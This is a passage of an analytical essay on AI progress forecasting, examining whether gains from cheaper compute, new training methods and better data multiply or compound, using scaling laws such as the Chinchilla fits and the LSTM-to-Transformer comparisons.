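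Speeding up separate parts of a calculation gives a combined speedup larger than the product of the individual ones. One critic also said that such speedups add instead of multiplying, but that is true only of the time saved. Suppose a run takes 100 minutes and spends half of that on attention, the part of the calculation that FlashAttention speeds up. Making attention three times faster saves 33 minutes, which speeds up the whole run by a factor of 1.5. Making the other half three times faster does the same. Doing both cuts the run to 33 minutes, a factor of 3, while the product of the two factors is 2.25.

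The participants also disagreed about how to credit inputs that are useless without each other. Developers now train models on large sets of problems with checkable answers, and one commenter pointed out that such data had little value before someone invented the method that learns from it. If the data and the method each give a gain of about 1x alone, the product of their separate gains is also about 1x, however much they achieve together.

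### From small recipes to a joint release

Nearly all these experiments combine methods with other methods. Gundlach and colleagues used a single text collection, and the speedrun's rules forbid changes to the data. None of them tests whether the factor of 10 from cheap chips multiplies with the 4 from a new method, or the 4 with the 3 from a new dataset. The direct test for language models was also run at about 10^15 FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, and interactions may differ at that larger scale. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026), which describes a network for tables of data, notes that its design changes interact and that some show a benefit only in longer runs.

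These results matter most for the factor of 4, and their effect depends on how it was obtained. If researchers measured it for the complete recipe in one experiment, it already includes any interaction between the methods. If a forecaster multiplied the results of separate removal tests, a shortfall like that in the individual runs would reduce the 4 to about 3, and the larger shortfall from the fitted curves would reduce it to 1.5. The joint release would then be worth about 90 or 45 instead of 120. When effective compute grows twelvefold a year, those reductions equal roughly one month and five months of growth, respectively. If the forecaster instead multiplied gains from methods added singly to the old recipe, the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the 4 needs hardly any correction, and the engine analogy suggests that it could be too low.

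## Methods whose advantage grows with compute

On the bigger runs that cheaper chips allow, the new method in the running example may be worth more than 4, or less. Some methods lose value with scale, as Sanderson and colleagues found when they tested several in a larger model. Methods that gain value with scale are the best evidence that a joint release can be worth more than the product of its parts.

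### What a steeper scaling law does

Suppose the old method's reducible loss is A · C^(−a) and the new method's is B · C^(−b). If the old method with compute C reaches the same loss as the new one with a smaller amount C′, then

A · C^(−a) = B · C′^(−b)

Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

The first factor is a constant. If the exponents a and b are equal, the second factor is 1 and the method gives the same gain at every scale, as forecasters usually assume. If b is larger than a, extra compute lowers the new method's loss faster and the gain grows. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks.

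Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as compute to the power of 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093), so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by about 3.6.

The table shows the effect of releasing the Transformer and a hundredfold increase in compute together. It starts from an LSTM whose loss is 3.4 above the floor, where the fitted gain is 7.9. The last two columns give the compute an LSTM or a Transformer would need to reach each loss, as a multiple of what the same architecture needs to reach the starting loss.

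| System | Loss above the floor | LSTM compute needed | Transformer compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original compute | 3.40 | 1 | 1 |
| LSTM, 100 times the compute | 2.50 | 100 | 28 |
| Transformer, original compute | 2.81 | 18 | 7.9 |
| Transformer, 100 times the compute | 1.83 | 10,500 | 790 |

Measured in Transformer compute, the separate gains multiply to about 220 and the joint gain is 790, or 3.6 times as much. Measured in LSTM compute, the separate gains multiply to about 1,800 and the joint gain is 10,500, or six times as much. The ratios differ because an LSTM needs more extra compute than a Transformer for the same further cut in loss. Earlier sections measured gains in the compute of the old method, here the LSTM, so six is the comparable figure and 3.6 the more cautious one. The interaction also appears in the loss column, where a hundredfold increase in compute cuts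 the LSTM's reducible loss by 27% and the Transformer's by 35%, so it isn't just an effect of the units.

If the method worth 4 in the running example had the same advantage in slope, the tenfold cheaper chips would raise the joint gain from 120 to about 290. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that difference equals a little over four months of growth. Few methods are likely to have such a large advantage in slope, since the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the slope far more than any other change Gundlach and colleagues tested.

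Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both start at 1, making the methods ten times better changes nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 1. Increasing compute alone tenfold raises capability tenfold, and increasing both tenfold raises it a hundredfold. In this model, a better method can be in full use for years with no visible effect until compute increases.

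### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same text collection. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia V100 chips. The team subtracted 1.9, an estimate of the lowest possible loss, from the measured losses and fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

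The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times to reach 2.5 above it. The second figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because on the fitted curve an LSTM reaches that loss only near 10^18 FLOP, while the training set-up implies that the largest LSTM used about 10^17.

Gundlach and colleagues also scaled up the old-style Transformer from the previous section, with its four components reverted together. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. A hundredfold increase in compute would raise the modern Transformer's advantage by only about a fifth, and they treat that advantage as constant. Using an older optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network after each step) instead of the standard one also made little difference to the exponent.

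They then extended the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360-fold, after a reduction for overlap between small refinements. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide their compute contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain in orders of magnitude (3.1 of 3.5). On runs of 10^16 FLOP, all the methods together might give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in a decade.

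The factor of 3.7 comes from a different kind of scale dependence. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow by about the same factor, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it.

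Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older Kaplan rule wastes if the newer rule is right. Their formula gives a gain from switching of a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost exactly 1 (no gain) at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The gain shrinks and then grows because the Kaplan rule is nearly right for runs of about 10^19 FLOP and gets worse for smaller or larger ones, so a simple difference in exponents can't describe it. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, but for many models only the developer knows whether that is true.

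Commentary written before Gundlach and colleagues revised their paper quotes larger totals. Epoch AI's newsletter mentions a gain of more than 20,000 times. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies rapid AI progress, gives 21,400 times. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Gundlach paper, attributed 91% of the total to the two scale-dependent changes. These figures also extend to 2025 compute levels, roughly fifteen times those of 2023, so the revision explains only part of the difference.

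### How much the extrapolation can bear

The total of 3,360 depends on a difference of 0.026 between two exponents, extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs. Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% in each direction. When they made the curves pass through the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and held the curve's other constant fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The wider range is less informative because the altered curves no longer pass through the measured losses.

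The excess from a joint release is less fragile because it involves a much shorter step. If the whole 25% applies to the LSTM's exponent, the sixfold excess for a hundredfold increase in compute could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 12, which is still well above 1.

A more basic worry is that the LSTMs may have performed worse than they could have. The random error in the fits is tiny, but it doesn't reflect how well the models were tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones, and they dropped a standard setting that hurt performance. But they acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at every size could narrow the gap or even change its slope. Similarly, researchers long thought the older optimizer that Gundlach and colleagues tested was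 inherently worse for Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Epoch AI's newsletter also raises the possibility that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale, in which case experiments on tiny models would reveal little about large ones. It describes better data as a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods for the recent gains that came without much growth in training compute.

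Other estimates give some support to the early part of the extrapolation. At 2017 levels of compute, the fitted curves put the Transformer's advantage at about 77 times. Ho and colleagues attributed a factor of 60 to the same transition, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. All of these are well above the 7.9 measured on tiny models. The wider literature is mixed. Several studies found that changing the design or the optimizer hardly affects the scaling exponent, but one on speech found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage probably did grow with compute, but the figure for 2023 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

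### Growth that depends on the baseline

Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how fast methods improve. Suppose developers train a modern Transformer every year with about four times the previous year's compute and change nothing else. Each model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which Gundlach and colleagues assume halves the compute needed at any scale. The gain from methods then grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, solely because the runs get bigger. The gain stays at a factor of 2 if the baseline is instead a Transformer without the mixture-of-experts design.

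A forecaster who multiplies a historical rate of progress in methods by the growth in compute may therefore count some of the effect of compute twice. The size of the error depends on how old the baseline is.

The choice of baseline also limits what we can infer about future releases from the Transformer's history, because developers already use Transformers. A hundredfold increase in compute would now be a gain of exactly 100 times when measured in Transformer compute, and would look larger only when measured in LSTM compute. A future joint release would be super-multiplicative in this way only if the new method had a steeper scaling law than the methods developers use at the time.

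### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses at any one step. Gundlach and colleagues found this design hard to test on tiny models and took their factor of 2 from earlier studies. Later work suggests that the gain is larger and grows with compute.

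In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and compared how much compute mixture-of-experts and ordinary designs needed to reach the same loss. Their architecture comparisons used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The fitted formula predicted that a mixture-of-experts design would reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained two larger models on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion at a time, while the ordinary model had 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. For the design they recommend, the fitted coefficients imply that the factor rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute.

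*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10^25. The estimates are based on over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, and the second is an extrapolation. A doubling over this range means that the gain rises by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute.

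Estimates of this design's value range from 2 to 20 or more, but the two fitted laws imply similarly slow growth. If the method in the running example behaved like this, tenfold cheaper chips would raise the joint gain from 120 to between 138 and 151, which is about an extra month of progress. The imaginary series of Transformers would also show growth of roughly 9% to 15% a year relative to the ordinary design, compared with zero when the factor was a constant 2.

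An earlier paper, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), fitted scaling laws for such designs across five orders of magnitude in model size. Krajewski and colleagues say those laws implied that the advantage disappears in sufficiently large models. They attribute the disagreement with their own results partly to the amount of training data, since the earlier study trained every model on 130 billion tokens.

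In the scaling laws fitted by Krajewski and colleagues, the part of the loss that depends on data falls faster for mixture-of-experts models than for ordinary ones (an exponent of 0.147 against 0.127), but the part that depends on model size falls more slowly (0.115 against 0.126). The mixture-of-experts advantage therefore shrinks if researchers enlarge the model and keep the data fixed, but grows if they increase both. So the same method can look sub-multiplicative or super-multiplicative with compute, depending on whether the data grows too.

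### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks this is probably the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years and that its value depends on scale. No study has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute. One reason to expect some dependence is that rewards can only reinforce successful attempts, so a model too weak to solve any of the problems has nothing to learn from.

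The most direct evidence is from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on records of human games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two stages. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the success rate by a roughly constant amount, and that amount grew about linearly with the logarithm of the pretraining data. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A check on mathematics with a billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

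The result depends on how success is measured. When Shen and colleagues gave the larger models sixteen attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

A larger model doesn't always gain more either. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same data, then trained both by reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics. The larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but it didn't improve more. The smaller model improved substantially more when 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text were added to its original 50 billion. This fits the chess result reasonably well, because the payoff there also rose with pretraining data. *Scaling Behaviors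 of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models do learn more efficiently from reinforcement learning, but each further increase in size helps less.

Among reinforcement-learning methods, one method's advantage over another can depend on scale much more strongly than a difference in exponents would imply. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing training recipes. They fitted S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling, and the ceiling differed between recipes. More precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Without this fix, the compute needed to reach a given score grows without limit as the score approaches 52%, so the fix's compute-equivalent gain does too. A hardware release would make such a fix far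 more valuable than small-budget tests could show. The researchers also found recipes that looked better on small budgets but fell behind on large ones, so a developer who relied on small tests would sometimes pick the wrong method.

### What waiting does to the gain

A method that improves efficiency by a constant factor adds the same gain whenever it arrives. Forethought points out that a scale-dependent method worth 3 times the compute if someone finds it today might be worth 100 times if they find it later, when runs are larger. With the exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, the rise from 3 to 100 times would take about 8,000 times more compute, or six years of growth at 4.5 times a year. An unused method of this kind is an algorithmic overhang that grows without further research, so releasing it later produces a larger step.

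A method whose advantage grows with compute could more plausibly go unused while training runs are small. Gundlach and colleagues note that such a method can look unimpressive in small tests, and some might even reduce performance there. When their fits are extended far below the data, the LSTM beats the Transformer under roughly 10^13 FLOP. As compute grows, the method's advantage becomes easier to notice. Forethought gives the example of a world that reached 2026 without the Transformer. Even a badly built Transformer would then be perhaps 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so somebody would notice. Larger runs may also steer researchers toward such methods. A method is therefore unlikely to go unused for very long and then release an enormous gain, unless something other than ignorance holds it back.

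Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a steeper exponent acts like a multiplier that grows with a model's compute. If cheap chips and a method with a steeper exponent arrive together, the developers with the largest clusters gain the most from both.

Forethought concludes that a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than earlier estimates implied, because many new methods would help less below the cap. It also concludes that the opposite policy, letting runs grow while discouraging research on methods, looks much weaker. One such proposal, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in methods. Forethought expects the undiscovered methods to become easier to find as the runs grow. If the restrictions did work for a few years and then failed, the methods would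 come into use on much larger runs, where the scale-dependent ones would help far more than when the restrictions began.

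## Why compute and data are worth more together than apart

Cheaper chips let a developer train a larger model, but a larger model needs more text to learn from. If nobody has that text, part of the new compute goes to waste. The best-known scaling law for language models gives an estimate of how much. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

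L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, here counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The first term, 1.69, is the floor. The second is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. People call this formula the Chinchilla law and use it with the estimate that a training run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

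The published numbers turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a graph and refitted the formula:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The team had also rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit worse. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the team's other two methods, while the original formula gives about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the practical advice to increase model size and the amount of text together still holds.

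### A hundredfold increase in compute

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is a convenient starting point. Its training takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. In the original formula, its size adds 0.0835 to the loss and its limited text adds 0.1632, for a reducible loss of 0.2466.

Suppose compute grows a hundredfold but the amount of text stays the same. If the model reads each token only once, all the new compute has to go into a larger model, with 7 trillion parameters. The size term falls to 0.0174 and the text term stays at 0.1632, so the reducible loss is 0.1806.

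To express this as effective compute, we can ask how much compute a developer with unlimited text would need to reach the same loss. Such a developer would divide the compute between model and text in the best way, and the reducible loss would then fall in proportion to C^(−0.1535), where the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28). The hundredfold increase is therefore worth

(0.2466/0.1806)^(1/0.1535) ≈ 7.6

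Suppose the text becomes unlimited but compute stays the same. Under the original formula, the best choice is a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. This lowers the reducible loss only to 0.2400, a gain of 1.2 in effective compute. With both releases, the developer can train 260 billion parameters on 38 trillion tokens and lower the reducible loss to 0.1183. The table gives the results for both versions of the formula.

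| | Reducible loss, original fit | Effective compute, original fit | Reducible loss, corrected fit | Effective compute, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.247 | 1 | 0.157 | 1 |
| 100 times the compute, same text | 0.181 | 7.6 | 0.092 | 20 |
| Same compute, unlimited text | 0.240 | 1.2 | 0.157 | 1.0 |
| Product of the separate gains | | 9.1 | | 20 |
| Both together | 0.118 | 119.5 | 0.069 | 100 |

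The joint gain is 13 times the product of the separate gains in the original fit and 5 times in the corrected one. These ratios are large because extra compute loses most of its benefit without more text, not because the two releases amplify each other. In the corrected fit, the joint gain is only the hundredfold increase in compute that the developer started with. The extra 19.5 in the original fit comes from its doubtful implication that Chinchilla should have been a smaller model trained on more text.

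Effective-compute accounting counts a hundredfold increase in compute as a factor of 100, which assumes there will be enough text to train on. In the running example, tenfold cheaper chips count as a factor of 10 only if the developer can also find about three times as much text. With the same text, the corrected formula gives a factor of about 6.6. If the dataset in the example improved the quality of the text without adding enough of it, the joint gain would be about 80 instead of 120, a difference of two months when effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

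Extra text is worth almost nothing before the compute arrives, because the developer already has as much text as its chips can use. Testing the new text with only the old compute would therefore make it look useless.

The shortfall grows from small to severe as the increase in compute gets larger. In the corrected fit, doubling the compute with the same text is worth 1.94, but a thousandfold increase is worth only 36. Even an infinitely large model would be worth no more than 61, because the text term remains. The original fit puts that ceiling at 15, so the errors in the published numbers greatly affect the estimate.

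### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements when each is of little use without the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Bicycle frames and pairs of wheels are perfect complements. The number of bicycles that can be built from a frames and b pairs of wheels is min{a, b}, the smaller of the two, so a spare frame adds nothing. Two brands of the same screw are perfect substitutes, so only the total number of screws, a + b, matters.

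Most pairs of inputs fall between perfect complements and perfect substitutes. The *elasticity of substitution* measures their position as the percentage by which a cost-conscious producer changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. At 1, the producer spends a fixed share of the budget on each input, whatever the prices. Below 1, the inputs count as complements.

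One participant in online debates about overhangs argued that they form only when the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1. Suppose output is min{a, b} and a producer has five units of each input. If a becomes twice as productive, output becomes min{2a, b}. Five units of a could now support an output of ten, but there is only enough b for five, so half of a sits idle until the producer gets more b. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, the producer could use all of a's added capacity immediately. This version of the example corrects two errors in the original, which wrote the new output as min{a/2, b}, making a half as productive, and located the overhang in b instead of a.

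This argument explains why sensible people might leave a valuable input unused, which many claims about overhangs don't explain. But "only" is too strong. Developers may leave a university group's better training method unused because they distrust it, even if it could substitute well for chips. Extra input is also seldom completely idle between the two extremes. The hundredfold increase in compute was still worth 7.6 or 20 without any new text.

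The same participant judged from a graph that model size and text were closer to perfect complements than to perfect substitutes, but did not calculate the elasticity. It follows from the Chinchilla law in a few steps. Write the law with general constants, as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. If a developer gives up a little text and wants to keep the same loss, the number of parameters it must add per token is

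(βB/αA) · N^(α+1)/D^(β+1)

If the two exponents are equal, this simplifies to (B/A) · (N/D)^(1+α). A developer who minimizes costs sets this rate equal to the price of a token relative to the price of a parameter. When that relative price rises by 1%, N/D must therefore rise by 1/(1 + α) percent, so the elasticity is

1/(1 + α)

An exponent of 0.34 gives an elasticity of 0.75, and one of 0.28 gives 0.78. When the exponents differ, the elasticity lies between the two values. The corrected exponents give 0.73 to 0.74. Model size and text are therefore mild complements, with an elasticity much closer to the dividing line of 1 than to zero. This elasticity describes how a developer trades parameters against tokens, and both use compute, so it isn't directly an elasticity between compute and text. But it explains why modest increases in compute lose so little without more text. The ceiling appears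 because, when the elasticity in such a formula is below 1, no amount of one input can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

### Do larger models gain more from extra text?

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and training text, so an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. All the interaction in the worked example comes from converting losses into compute. Newer measurements suggest that size and text also interact in their effect on the loss itself.

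Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, analysed two sets of runs, one with 404 combinations of model size and text and one with 134. They estimated how the benefit of extra text changes as the model grows. An additive law requires that change to be exactly zero, but it was nonzero throughout, and mostly in the direction of larger models gaining more. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

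L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On the largest runs held out from their own set, this reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The new power doesn't affect the derivation above, because two combinations of N and D that give the same sum still give the same loss. The elasticity is still 1/(1 + α) when the exponents are equal. The factors in the worked example also depend only on which combinations give equal losses, so the interaction that Videau and colleagues found would change those factors only by changing the fitted constants inside the brackets.

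The interaction also appears when developers reuse scarce text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and tuned the number of passes over the text for each combination of model size and token count. The penalty for having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million grew with model size, whereas an additive law predicts the same penalty for every model.

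### Reading the same text again

The worked example assumed that a model reads each token once, but a developer with spare compute can train on the same text several times. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the Chinchilla law can't represent this properly, because it doesn't distinguish the number of tokens a model has read from the number of different tokens available. It also can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

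The classic study of repetition is from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted a formula in which each further pass is worth less than the last. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, the text is worth

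U + 15U · (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. Nine passes are then worth about 7.2 times the original text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. If this held in the worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute would be worth about 80 without any new text. That is far better than 20, but probably too optimistic, since it leaves out the diminishing value of extra parameters that Muennighoff and colleagues also found.

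More recent measurements are less generous. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training directly with runs on fresh text, for models of 23 to 361 million parameters. The second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D includes the repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to about five and a half passes. The 2023 formula still gives repeated tokens 86% of the value of fresh ones at that point.

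Chai and Xiong also estimated how best to use increasing amounts of compute on a fixed text. Model size and the number of passes should grow together, up to a point. For collections of 0.5 and 1 billion tokens, the predicted loss was lowest after five or six passes, at roughly forty times the compute of the best single-pass run. Compute beyond that made the model worse. If the same were true at Chinchilla's scale, a developer who received a hundred times the compute and no new text would do better to leave more than half of it unused. But this is a long extrapolation, because Chinchilla is about 200 times larger than the largest model behind these predictions.

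Chai and Xiong found that training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving on was much worse than spreading the repeats across the whole run.

### Methods that make text go further

The forty-fold limit depends on how the model is trained. Weight decay, a standard part of training, keeps pulling a network's parameters toward zero, which makes memorization harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the harm from repeating data as an overfitting penalty and finds that strong weight decay cuts it by about 70%.

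Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low a model's loss could go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They started with 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, the best loss was 3.75, and further passes over the text or larger models eventually made it rise. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

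The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that last figure, even though it already repeats its text. That estimate extrapolates both the size and the number of models to infinity. Without the extrapolation, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each together achieved a 3.75-fold gain. The gains were similar at every amount of text up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves predict that they would persist beyond it. If they do, they would multiply the gain from releasing new text.

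These methods make cheap compute useful when text is scarce. They would have been much less attractive when compute was scarce, because training five models takes five times the FLOP. Xu and colleagues tested another such method, whose benefit also rises with model size. It hides random words in a second copy of the input, which requires extra compute at every step. The reduction in loss grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the two largest, and overall the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

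Developers can also use compute to make new text. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model outperformed its teacher and matched the estimated 3.43 limit for arbitrarily large single models. This is surprising because the teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens of real text. The new model probably did better because it combined what the teacher learned with what it learned itself from the real text, much as averaging several models combines what each has learned.

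Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into the training text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

The supply of distinct text may also shrink as models improve. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), two differently worded documents with the same meaning push a capable model's parameters in the same direction, so the second teaches it little. A weaker model would still learn from both. Larger collections contain more of these near-repeats. Large models may therefore run short of useful text sooner than we would expect from counting tokens, which would make compute and new text stronger complements.

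The worked example is therefore an upper estimate of how much compute depends on new text. The figure of 20 assumes a single pass over the data and no change of method. Compute alone is probably worth more than the example implies, but the evidence comes from much smaller models. The largest model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained had only about an eighth of Chinchilla's parameters.

### When more compute makes better data less valuable

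Compute and data can partly replace each other, as in data filtering. Most web text is poor quality, and developers usually discard the great majority of it before training. This keeps a small model from using its limited compute on junk. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful.

Researchers took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of 15 million parameters and up for varying lengths of time. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but for models of 330 million parameters or more, it gave the best results at high compute. Large models could even learn from documents whose words had been shuffled.

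The larger the collection of text, the more training a model needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text beat text selected by a standard filter after about one pass over a collection of 670 million tokens, but took about ten passes over a collection of 10 billion. Extrapolating to a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimated that filtering would stop helping at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they knew of.

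An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), found the same pattern in models that learn from images and captions. Keeping only the top 10% to 20% of examples by quality worked best in short training runs. In runs twenty times longer, looser filters did better, because with strict filters the models trained on the same examples too many times.

Multiplying a filter's gain on small runs by the gain from a large increase in compute would therefore overestimate the combined gain. The tenfold increase in the running example is probably too small for this to matter much at the scale of the whole web. In a specialized field with little text, the crossover would come much sooner.

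In the same experiments, the discarded web pages are a data overhang that has little or negative value to small models but becomes useful to large ones. Compute is therefore a substitute for the filter and a complement to the text it removes.

### Better data counted as better methods

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. His evidence, summarized in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

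Anson Ho, who wrote the newsletter, found the point about synthetic data the strongest. His example was DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first, so the example doesn't show that the compute needed for the whole process fell 33-fold.

Ho was not fully convinced that better data could explain the speed of progress. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs, and still found very fast improvement. But better data would help explain why the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, are not very different, even though a tenfold improvement every year would make the later model about a million times more efficient.

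If Millidge is right, forecasters need to know what kind of data improvement produced the 4 in the running example before they combine it with cheaper chips. A gain from strict filtering should shrink on larger runs, while a gain from a larger supply of useful text, including synthetic text, should persist or grow because larger models have more use for it.

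## How often independent releases would coincide by chance

In the running example, cheap chips, a new method and a new dataset come into use in the same year by assumption. A simple probability model shows how often that would happen without a common cause.

Suppose that breakthroughs in hardware, methods and data each arrive once in five years on average. The model assumes that a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment, so a long gap never makes one overdue. It also assumes that one kind of breakthrough doesn't change the chance of another (the next section drops this), and that developers use each one as soon as it arrives. The chance of at least one breakthrough of a given kind in a given year is then

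p = 1 − e^(−1/5) ≈ 0.18

All three kinds arrive in the same year with probability p³, about 0.6%, or once in about 170 years. At least two kinds arrive in the same year with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, about 8.7%, or once in eleven or twelve years. Over a decade, there is a 60% chance of at least one year with two or more kinds, but only a 6% chance of a year with all three.

Five years is a round number, not an estimate, and the chance of all three coinciding is very sensitive to it. All three would arrive in the same year 6% of the time if each kind of release came every two years on average, but less than once in a thousand years if each came every ten.

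### Near misses and combinations nobody named in advance

The calculation assigns a chip released in December and a method released the following January to different years, although most people would see them as simultaneous. If we count any twelve-month period instead of calendar years, a breakthrough is followed by both of the other kinds about once in 50 years, and by at least one of them about once in five years.

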